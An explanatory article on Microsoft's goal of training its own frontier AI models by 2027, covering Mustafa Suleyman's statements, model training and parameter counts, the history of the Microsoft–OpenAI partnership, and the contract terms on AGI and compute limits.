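# Microsoft's goal of building frontier AI models of its own by 2027

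## What did Suleyman say Microsoft would build by 2027?

Microsoft has built its AI products on OpenAI's models for years. In April 2026, it announced a goal of training its own frontier models by 2027. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world when it is released.

Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the goal, co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024. He runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own models, whose names begin with "MAI". OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, makes the Claude models. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's. Copilot is Microsoft's brand of AI assistants for office work, programming and everyday use.

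### The interviews of April 2026

In an interview published on 2 April as *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), Suleyman told Bloomberg, "We must deliver the absolute frontier," and said, "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art". Bloomberg paraphrased the rest of that sentence, writing that the goal covered models that can respond to or generate text, images and audio. It described the plan as part of a push to build in-house alternatives to the most powerful tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

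Suleyman had already used the phrase "absolute frontier" with Fortune (2025) the previous November, to describe the culture he wanted in his team, but the 2027 date was new. He called the goal an "objective", which is weaker than a promise. The list of text, images and audio is the reporter's paraphrase, but the same day Suleyman told the technology site VentureBeat that Microsoft would deliver "state of the art models across all modalities", meaning kinds of data such as text or sound.

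He was franker about Microsoft's starting point in an interview with the Financial Times, *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*. "We are not able to build models in the very largest scale yet," he said, adding that growing computing capacity would change that "later this year", meaning 2026. For now, Microsoft was "competing in the mid-class range", which he called the optimal balance of cost, performance, quality and large-scale use. That may be true, but Microsoft has an obvious reason to say so, because it cannot yet build the largest models.

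Microsoft released a speech transcription model that day, and a revised contract with OpenAI had already freed it to compete at the frontier. But the Financial Times noted that Microsoft had yet to release a language model that could compete in coding and text generation, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led the market. *Microsoft Plans to Build Advanced AI Models by 2027*, an article on the trade site eWeek, treated the announcement as a confirmation of sorts that Microsoft's models were not yet as good as those three companies' models.

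### What "scale" means

Suleyman's remark about scale is easier to understand with some background on how developers build these models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can also split images and sound into tokens.

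The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. With text, the model usually predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each error. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

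Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

Suleyman puts great weight on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the keynote speech *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he said that the compute used to train frontier models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years, or a little over sixfold a year, and would grow another thousandfold in the next few years. If he is right, a company that doesn't increase its compute will quickly fall behind. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting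 models compute for longer when they answer. Microsoft's lack of the largest training runs in April 2026 was therefore a serious handicap, but it did not rule out good results.

A model's size can be measured in two ways, because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. This design splits much of the network into parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes every parameter in the model, while the active count includes only those used to process a single token.

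Microsoft's own reasoning model, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is an example. Its product page lists about 1 trillion total parameters and 35 billion active ones, or 3.5%. Glenn Lockwood, whose website collects technical notes on AI models, records that the model has 512 experts and uses 8 at a time. That is only 1.6% of the experts, but the active share of parameters is higher because the parts of the network outside the experts run for every token. On these figures, roughly 20 billion parameters always run and the eight experts add about 15 billion.

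The distinction matters for cost. A common approximation puts pre-training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Lockwood gives 30 trillion tokens for the pre-training of the underlying base model, so the estimate is:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model that used all trillion parameters for every token would need almost 29 times as much computation. Even specialists can confuse total and active parameter counts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who writes about new models, first mistook Microsoft's active counts for totals and later published a correction. He had listed a smaller Microsoft model at 5 billion parameters when it had 137 billion.

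Distillation would be an easier way to catch up. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student imitates abilities its developer did not have to build from scratch. Suleyman told Semafor in June 2026 that he refuses to let Microsoft distil from existing models. That makes the 2027 goal harder to reach, but it would also make success better evidence of what Microsoft can build itself, since a good score could not come simply from imitating OpenAI's models.

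In technical writing, "state of the art" usually means the best result so far on some benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A company that publishes its own results chooses which benchmarks to show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because tests leave out much of the complication of real work.

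### Capability: how good is "state of the art"?

Taken literally, "state of the art" (SOTA) means first place. "Absolute frontier" suggests the same, as does *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, the March 2026 memo in which Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reorganised the company's AI work. Suleyman wrote in it that Microsoft now had everything it needed to build "truly SOTA models".

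In the same week as the Bloomberg interview, however, Suleyman told Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that "there's actually an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier." He said Microsoft can use preview versions of the world's best models, both in its products and in its own development work. Albergotti suspected that Suleyman was partly making the best of a bad position, which seems fair. Still, someone who expects to be first within months does not usually talk this way. Suleyman told VentureBeat that Microsoft was already a top-three laboratory, just under OpenAI and Google's Gemini. In June he told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been state of the art a few months earlier.

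Suleyman also emphasized price. He told VentureBeat that his mission was to be able to provide the state of the art at "the best efficiency, the cheapest price", "if Microsoft ever needs it". The last phrase makes the goal sound partly like insurance. In June he spoke to Semafor about becoming the lowest-cost player on the frontier. By November 2026, a product announcement emphasized cost in its headline, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

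Being the best at a given price is a commercial achievement, but it is a poor test of this goal. If a model counts as best at its price when no rival offers equal or better results for the same money or less, a weak model can pass by being cheap enough. Microsoft AI's phrase for the medium-sized MAI-Thinking-1, "among the strongest in its class", has the same problem because the result depends on who defines the class.

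If the goal meant first place, whether Microsoft had met it would depend on the day someone checked, because the lead can change with each major release and a company might hold it for only a fortnight. Matching the leaders is the most reasonable standard, and it fits the stated purpose of building alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best tools. Google belongs in the comparison too, since both the Financial Times and eWeek counted it among the leaders.

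The capability test is whether Microsoft's best released models roughly match the best released models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same date, preferably in tests run by someone other than Microsoft. The date matters because a model that equals last spring's leader has not reached the state of the art. In that case, the useful measure is how many months Microsoft is behind. Price also matters, but a low price cannot make up for a missing capability.

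Suleyman's group is called the Superintelligence team, but the name does not help to settle what standard its models should meet. When Hayden Field (2026) asked him about the term, in *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business*, he defined it by whether models can deliver "product value" for the enterprises that depend on Microsoft. A fairly ordinary model might meet that definition, though most people would take superintelligence to mean something well beyond today's best models.

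### Range: one model or several?

"Across" text, images and audio could mean a single model that handles all three, or separate models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of one model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with other software.

Suleyman's wording suggests a family of models. He said "models", in the plural, to VentureBeat, which fits what Microsoft was selling that week: separate models for turning speech into text, turning text into speech, and producing images. He did not say that Microsoft would build a single multimodal model.

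Bloomberg's phrase "respond to or generate" is also ambiguous. Understanding a photograph and drawing a picture are different abilities, as are transcribing speech and producing it. On a generous reading of "or", Microsoft could claim to have met the goal for images with a model that can interpret them but not create them. A stricter reading would require both abilities in every medium.

To pass a workable range test, Microsoft would need state-of-the-art performance in each of the three media, with one model or several. The test would separately record which directions each model covers. Strength in one medium could not offset weakness in another, which matters most for text. VentureBeat pointed out in April that Microsoft's specialised audio and image models did not do the general reasoning and text generation that underpin ChatGPT and Copilot, and that building a competitive large language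 model was far harder and more expensive.

### Date: when does "by 2027" run out?

Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, so the deadline would be 1 January 2027. Companies often mean some time during the year, which would make it 31 December. The two readings are a year apart, which is a long time in AI development.

The later date fits Suleyman's other statements. He told the Financial Times that the capacity for the largest models would arrive later in 2026. Pre-training takes weeks or months, followed by post-training and testing, so a very large model begun in late 2026 is unlikely to be ready by the start of 2027. eWeek described the goal as a 12- to 18-month plan, which would end between April and October 2027 if counted from April 2026.

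Other statements give longer timetables. Suleyman told the Financial Times that the mission was "AI self-sufficiency" over "the next two or three years", which runs to the spring of 2028 or 2029. VentureBeat reported a roadmap covering two, three or four years. In the March memo, he wrote of delivering world-class models over the next five years.

These statements are partly consistent. Self-sufficiency could reasonably take longer than building a state-of-the-art model, because it means being able to run Microsoft's products without anyone else's models. But Suleyman also told the Financial Times that the investment in chips and data was meant to bring Microsoft to the state of the art "over the next few years", whereas he had given Bloomberg a date of 2027 for the same goal.

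Only the Bloomberg version has a timeframe that can be checked. The date test therefore runs to 31 December 2027, with an early check at the start of that year. A model that Microsoft finishes in 2027 but doesn't release until 2028 would miss the deadline, because nobody outside the company could have compared it with rival models in time.

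## How did Microsoft go from using OpenAI's models to training its own?

In 2019, Microsoft's leaders decided to fund OpenAI and build products on its research, although co-founder Bill Gates wanted the company to develop the technology itself. Microsoft is now returning to the option its leaders turned down and training its own frontier models.

Much of the evidence about that decision comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from the case. Musk's side chose its exhibits to support his claims, so the record is partial. But the emails were written when the decisions were being made, so they are better evidence than most of what executives have said since.

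### The bet on OpenAI

Microsoft began as OpenAI's supplier. In 2016 it won OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, as a customer from Amazon by offering $50 million worth of computing over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers fitted with Nvidia's latest GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, for a system that would play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought they would lose too much money on it, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

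Google's progress helped change Scott's mind. In June 2019 he wrote in an email to Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after looking into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted a deal with OpenAI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the other approaches of the time.

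In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought the cap was so high that it hardly limited them. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from the investment itself.

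Scott worried about Microsoft's own ability to train models. The investment let Microsoft work around that weakness but did not fix it, because the researchers learning to train ever larger language models worked for OpenAI.

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. It did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced a further $10 billion. Quartz (2026) put the total at more than $13 billion. Nadella saw a danger in the arrangement. He wrote in an April 2022 email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM's personal computers had run on Microsoft's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft eventually gained far more from the partnership than IBM did.

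### Products that ran on OpenAI's models

By then Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models under its own brands. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, appeared as a preview in June 2021. It used Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further on code. In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot that used an early version of GPT-4, to its search engine. A month later it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, which brought OpenAI's models into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams.

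This gave Microsoft a head start over Google and Amazon in selling AI to businesses, but it also tied the company's most important new products to a supplier it did not control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor. Nadella and Scott heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Over the weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion. Altman got his job back within days, so Microsoft never had to use the plan.

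Four months later Microsoft hired the head of another AI laboratory. The timing suggests a connection, though GeekWire's documents do not establish one.

### Inflection and the first MAI-1

Suleyman came from Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded after leaving Google. According to HITB's *New Microsoft AI model may challenge GPT-4 and Google Gemini*, Microsoft paid $650 million for most of Inflection's staff and its intellectual property, without buying the company itself. On 19 March 2024 it announced the new division, Microsoft AI, under Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, Inflection's former chief scientist. Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026) lists the division's original duties as Copilot, consumer AI products and related model research. Training models was therefore only part of Suleyman's job, and for his first two years he also ran consumer products.

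Microsoft knew how to train language models before he arrived, but the ones it was releasing were small. Its Phi-3 models, released in spring 2024, had 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, according to DailyAI's *Microsoft reportedly building a 500B LLM called MAI-1* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, more than ten times as many as the largest Phi-3 model. Small models are cheap to run, and some fit on a phone or laptop, but they could not replace GPT-4, which powered Copilot.

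In May 2024 the technology publication The Information, citing two Microsoft employees, reported that Microsoft was training a much bigger model, called MAI-1 internally, with about 500 billion parameters. According to the South China Morning Post's summary of the report, *Microsoft building new AI model separate from OpenAI’s GPT*, Suleyman was overseeing the work, and Microsoft had not decided what the model was for because that would depend on how well it performed. Microsoft declined to comment.

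At the reported 500 billion parameters, MAI-1 would have been about 36 times as large as the biggest Phi-3 model. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reportedly developing MAI-1 AI model with 500B parameters* (2024) compared it with unconfirmed figures of 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and 1.6 trillion for Google's Gemini Ultra. These comparisons are rough, since nobody outside the companies knew the active parameter counts. Still, the report was the first good sign that Microsoft wanted a general-purpose model in the same class as OpenAI's.

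The Information's sources thought Microsoft might preview MAI-1 at its Build conference later that month. Microsoft did not, and a model with that name didn't become public for another 15 months.

Meanwhile, Microsoft AI released MAI-DS-R1, which Systems Analysis Wiki dates to May 2025. It was a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model whose Chinese developer had made its weights free to download. Microsoft trained it further on about 110,000 safety examples and 350,000 examples in several languages, partly so that it would answer questions on subjects the original avoided. In Microsoft's own test, it answered 99.3% of such questions. The project gave Microsoft AI practice in post-training but not in pre-training, which DeepSeek had already done.

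### MAI-1-preview and MAI-Voice-1

On 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI announced MAI-1-preview and MAI-Voice-1 in *Two in-house models in support of our mission*. It described MAI-1-preview as its first foundation model "trained end-to-end", meaning that the company had done both the pre-training and the post-training. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many uses.

MAI-1-preview is a mixture-of-experts model that Microsoft trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The company did not publish the number of parameters or training tokens, so it is impossible to calculate the training compute or tell whether this was the 500-billion-parameter model described in the 2024 reports. Çelebi (2025), in *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*, wrote that Microsoft also used a cluster of newer GB200 chips for the training, but Microsoft mentioned only the H100s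 in its post.

Microsoft aimed the model at consumers, who mostly want it to follow instructions and answer everyday questions. It offered access to selected testers and planned to try the model in some of Copilot's text features over the following weeks. It also put the model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

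Pedchenko reported in *Microsoft is testing an entirely proprietary AI model* that MAI-1-preview ranked 13th for text on LMArena on the day of its release. Çelebi noted that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were ahead of it. Leading companies often have several models on the list, so the twelve models ahead did not necessarily come from twelve companies. But LMArena's voters reward the kind of helpful everyday answer that Microsoft had designed the model to give, so it was unlikely to do better at harder work such as programming. It was a respectable first attempt, but not a frontier model.

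MAI-Voice-1, which turns text into speech, was closer to a finished product. Microsoft was already using it to read the news in Copilot Daily and to voice Copilot's podcasts, and it could perform one speaker or several. Microsoft said the model could produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU. That figure measures efficiency rather than how natural the voice sounds, but efficiency was the goal. Engadget's *Microsoft introduces a pair of in-house AI models* reports that Suleyman had told Semafor his team developed both models with cost in mind.

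Neither release replaced OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI wrote that it would keep using the best models from its own team, its partners and the open-source community. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model* cited a CNBC report from that week that the AI features in Bing, Windows 11 and other Microsoft products still ran mainly on OpenAI's models. But Microsoft was now hiring as though it meant to compete. According to Çelebi, it had recruited about two dozen researchers from Google DeepMind in recent months.

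### The Superintelligence Team

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how far Microsoft could go on its own until a revised agreement lifted that restriction in October 2025. On 6 November, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that stays under human control.

At first, Microsoft staffed the team largely with people it already had. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Simonyan, by then chief scientist of Microsoft AI, would move to the new work along with other senior researchers. Suleyman told Axios that he was also looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". By the following March, Microsoft had hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

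Suleyman has given two starting dates for the effort. When he announced the team, he told Fortune that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, a period that would include the training of MAI-1-preview. In a June 2026 interview with The Verge, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he said he had been assembling the team and building computing clusters big enough to train frontier models since October 2025. Both dates can be right if the first year was preparation and the serious attempt began with the new contract. Counting from October 2025, Suleyman set the 2027 goal only about six months after Microsoft started trying to build frontier models.

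### The March 2026 reorganisation

Until March 2026 Suleyman ran the consumer version of Copilot as well as Microsoft's model-building. On 17 March Nadella merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the combined product, leaving Suleyman to build models. Andreou had run product and growth at Microsoft AI and, before that, had been a senior vice-president at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. He now reported directly to Nadella, as did Suleyman.

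Nadella and Suleyman presented the change as a plan they had been preparing for some time. In his half of the memo, Nadella said he wanted the models to bring good evaluation results, lower running costs, progress on what business customers need, and research breakthroughs. Suleyman wrote that he would stay involved in Copilot's strategy, and he joined a Copilot leadership team with Andreou and three other executives so that the model and product teams would keep working together.

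Copilot was also struggling. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) reported that Microsoft was rushing to improve the assistant and get more people to use it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, which confused customers. Semafor later judged that Microsoft had moved first but lost its lead to ChatGPT among consumers and to Claude and the code editor Cursor among programmers.

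Losing Copilot hardly seems like a reward for Suleyman, who had run the consumer version for two years while ChatGPT pulled further ahead. But training a frontier model is a full-time job, and Microsoft now had a senior executive with few other duties. The change also made it clearer who would be responsible if the 2027 goal failed.

### Who runs the work now

Suleyman still ran Microsoft AI in late November 2026, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported on his worries about AI systems that improve AI. The most important figure under him is probably Ali Farhadi, a computer vision specialist and professor at the University of Washington. In August GeekWire identified Farhadi as head of the Superintelligence team and corporate vice-president of AI. In May it had named Suleyman as the team's leader. It did not describe a handover, and Farhadi most likely manages the team while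 Suleyman runs the wider division.

Farhadi sold a start-up, Xnor.ai, to Apple and led machine learning work there. In July 2023 he became chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. He joined Microsoft in March 2026, a week after the reorganisation. GeekWire reported that three colleagues were coming with him: Hanna Hajishirzi, a leader of Ai2's OLMo language models; Ranjay Krishna, who led its Molmo models for text and images; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer.

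By May, Microsoft had recruited at least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire. A Microsoft spokesperson said the recruits were working on the Superintelligence team's central mission and on post-training.

OLMo is unusual because Ai2 publishes nearly everything about it: the weights, training data, code and testing tools. Its developers have worked on every stage of building a language model with far less money than OpenAI or Google, which should make them valuable to a company that wants to cut costs. But they had not trained models at the very largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said that such work was "really hard to do" inside a nonprofit. Ai2's main funder was also turning towards practical uses of AI, so researchers who wanted to build bigger models had good reason to leave. Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 in June, soon after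 they arrived, so their influence is more likely to show in later models.

Farhadi describes the goal rather differently from Suleyman. He told GeekWire in August that companies would now compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment, not just on model size and benchmark scores. He argued that a narrower model beats a bigger one for much business work, and his team was building one for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. This approach makes sense for Microsoft's customers but is less obviously a way to match the best general-purpose models by 2027. Farhadi said, however, that the team was also building general-purpose models.

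In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a laboratory of about 50 people in its research division, into Microsoft AI. The laboratory had developed AutoGen, a framework for coordinating AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. John Langford, a machine learning researcher who had helped found the laboratory, soon left. He wrote in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026) that its other founding leaders seemed to have reached the same conclusion.

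Langford complained that the former Inflection staff who lead Microsoft AI believe in scaling, or improving models with more computing power and data, and are "aggressively not" interested in research. He pointed to experiments by the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant of one of his laboratory's designs might perform like a model twice its size. If that is right, it would save a great deal of money. Microsoft Research answered that AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).

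Langford is not neutral, since he could not get Microsoft AI to take his own ideas seriously. He knew of at least four separate efforts to build the software for creating models, which gives some support to the case for merging the teams. He also conceded that scaling brings more predictable returns than research. With a deadline in 2027, Microsoft has good reason to prefer the predictable method. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are scaling up too, so Microsoft may need better ideas to catch them.

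## What did Microsoft's contract with OpenAI forbid, and what changed?

Until the companies revised it in October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own and limited how much computing it could use to train a model. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In April 2026 the companies rewrote the contract again and dropped most of the terms that depended on AGI.

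Microsoft and OpenAI announced both agreements in short blog posts. The evidence about the earlier limits is weaker and comes mostly from Suleyman, unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" mattered because the contract let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The clause was meant to prevent a single business from owning a technology that might change the world.

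The 36-page contract became public during the trial of Musk's case. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's 2018 charter used almost the same words. They suit a statement of ambition but are a poor basis for a commercial contract, because lawyers could argue for years about which work counts, or whether a system that needs some supervision is "highly autonomous".

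Microsoft had generous rights as long as nobody declared AGI. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. That October, Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of the model to use in its own products, but could still offer GPT-3 to everyone else through an API. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The message appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

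When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI", The Information reported. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits owed to its investors, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the board's method for deciding this.

Reports of the sum differ slightly. The Decoder gives $92 billion as Microsoft's maximum at the time, while Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report of about $100 billion for all the earliest investors, including Microsoft. Both can be right if Microsoft was due most of the total. The court case later supported the lower figure, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reports from Microsoft's planning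 documents of early 2023. A profit test is easier to apply than the 2019 definition, but it has little to do with general intelligence.

### The ban and the cap

The AGI clause threatened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Other terms restricted what Microsoft could build for itself.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. Suleyman later confirmed this to Business Insider. According to TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, he said the clause had kept Microsoft from building frontier models, so it had to focus on smaller projects and on post-training OpenAI's models for particular uses.

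Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. They wrote that the cap was in FLOPS, which they explained as calculations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. But they also described FLOPS as a rough guide to the total computing used in training, which is probably what the contract limited. They did not give the size of the cap. Suleyman told them the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

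A cap on training compute would not have directly limited a model's total parameters, so Microsoft could have stayed under it with a very large mixture-of-experts model. The 2024 reports of a 500-billion-parameter MAI-1 therefore don't contradict Suleyman's account. But the cap would have made it hard to increase active parameters and training data together, which is the usual way to improve a base model.

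The companies came close to confirming the ban when they announced the October 2025 agreement. They wrote that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that it could not before. The evidence for the earlier cap is weaker and comes mainly from Suleyman and the Fortune article. Suleyman also has a reason to emphasise both limits, because they help to explain why Microsoft's models were behind.

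The contract's restrictions were probably not the whole explanation. The Information reported that Suleyman's team had trouble replicating OpenAI's models even though Microsoft had rights to the technology. He complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations, and raised the matter with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI shared information selectively, so Microsoft's researchers struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

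By mid-2025 both companies wanted a new contract. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business, and it wanted to reduce the share of revenue it paid Microsoft, reportedly 20%. Microsoft withheld its approval while it tried to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. Altman suggested that AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and argued that the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. If OpenAI's board shared Altman's view, Microsoft could lose its rights within a few years.

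### The agreement of 28 October 2025

In October, the companies settled on new terms, which OpenAI (2025) listed in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft also supported the restructuring, which left it with roughly 27% of OpenAI.

The most important change for Microsoft AI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". Microsoft no longer had to wait until 2030, and it could work with OpenAI's competitors.

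If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but described them as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If training compute keeps growing at a little over sixfold a year, the historical rate that Suleyman gave in his Build speech, it will rise about 55-fold between the October 2025 agreement and the end of 2027. The thresholds could by then be too low for a frontier model.

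Microsoft can avoid the thresholds by building models without OpenAI's IP. Suleyman's refusal to distil from other companies' models should help, since training on OpenAI's outputs might well count as using its IP. But if Microsoft trained a model from scratch with a technique its engineers had learned from OpenAI, the two companies could easily disagree about whether the thresholds applied.

The agreement also required an independent panel of experts to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft from a decision by OpenAI's board alone. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need.

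Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, two years longer than before. They would also cover models that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology but lose its exclusive rights. The deal excluded OpenAI's future consumer hardware.

The companies set different terms for "research IP", which they defined as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. Microsoft would keep its rights to these methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. It excluded model architectures, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology, and Microsoft would continue to have rights to all of these.

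Lockwood found this distinction unclear and wondered whether Microsoft had rights to both kinds of IP on different terms. That is the most natural reading, but it leaves unclear what rights Microsoft has to a model that OpenAI never releases, because the model counts as research IP but its weights apparently do not. This could matter a good deal if OpenAI kept its best models for its own use.

The main benefit for Azure was that, until AGI, it would remain the only cloud through which customers could use OpenAI's models by API. The agreement made an exception for American national security agencies, which could now get API access through any provider. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but any API products had to run on Azure. Non-API products could run on any cloud.

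OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new computing OpenAI needed. The companies gave no timetable for the purchases. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period. OpenAI could also release models with downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria.

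### The clause behind the 2027 goal

The 2027 goal depends on the clause that lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. In an interview The Verge published on 2 April 2026, Suleyman said that renegotiating the contract had "unlocked" Microsoft's ability to pursue superintelligence. He said he had been preparing for his new role for up to nine months and had started planning before the companies signed the new contract.

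He gave The Verge a fuller account in June. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s AI chief insists he’s not posting thirst traps on main* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had spent the previous 15 to 18 months reestablishing its relationship with OpenAI. The October contract extended the partnership while also, in his words, "crucially freeing us up to be able to pursue superintelligence independently".

Microsoft did not need permission to build AGI just to build a state-of-the-art model. The leading models of 2025 did not meet the 2019 definition of AGI, or at least OpenAI had not declared that they did. The cap on training compute was probably the greater obstacle, because a frontier model needs a great deal of compute whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The companies did not mention the old cap in October. The only thresholds they described apply to models that use OpenAI's IP, so Microsoft's independent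 models appear to have no limit. Suleyman took it that way, saying in November 2025 that Microsoft must now "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and compute (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*).

But that same month, Suleyman acknowledged to Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to self-sufficiency.

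### The joint statement of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business is Azure's largest competitor. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

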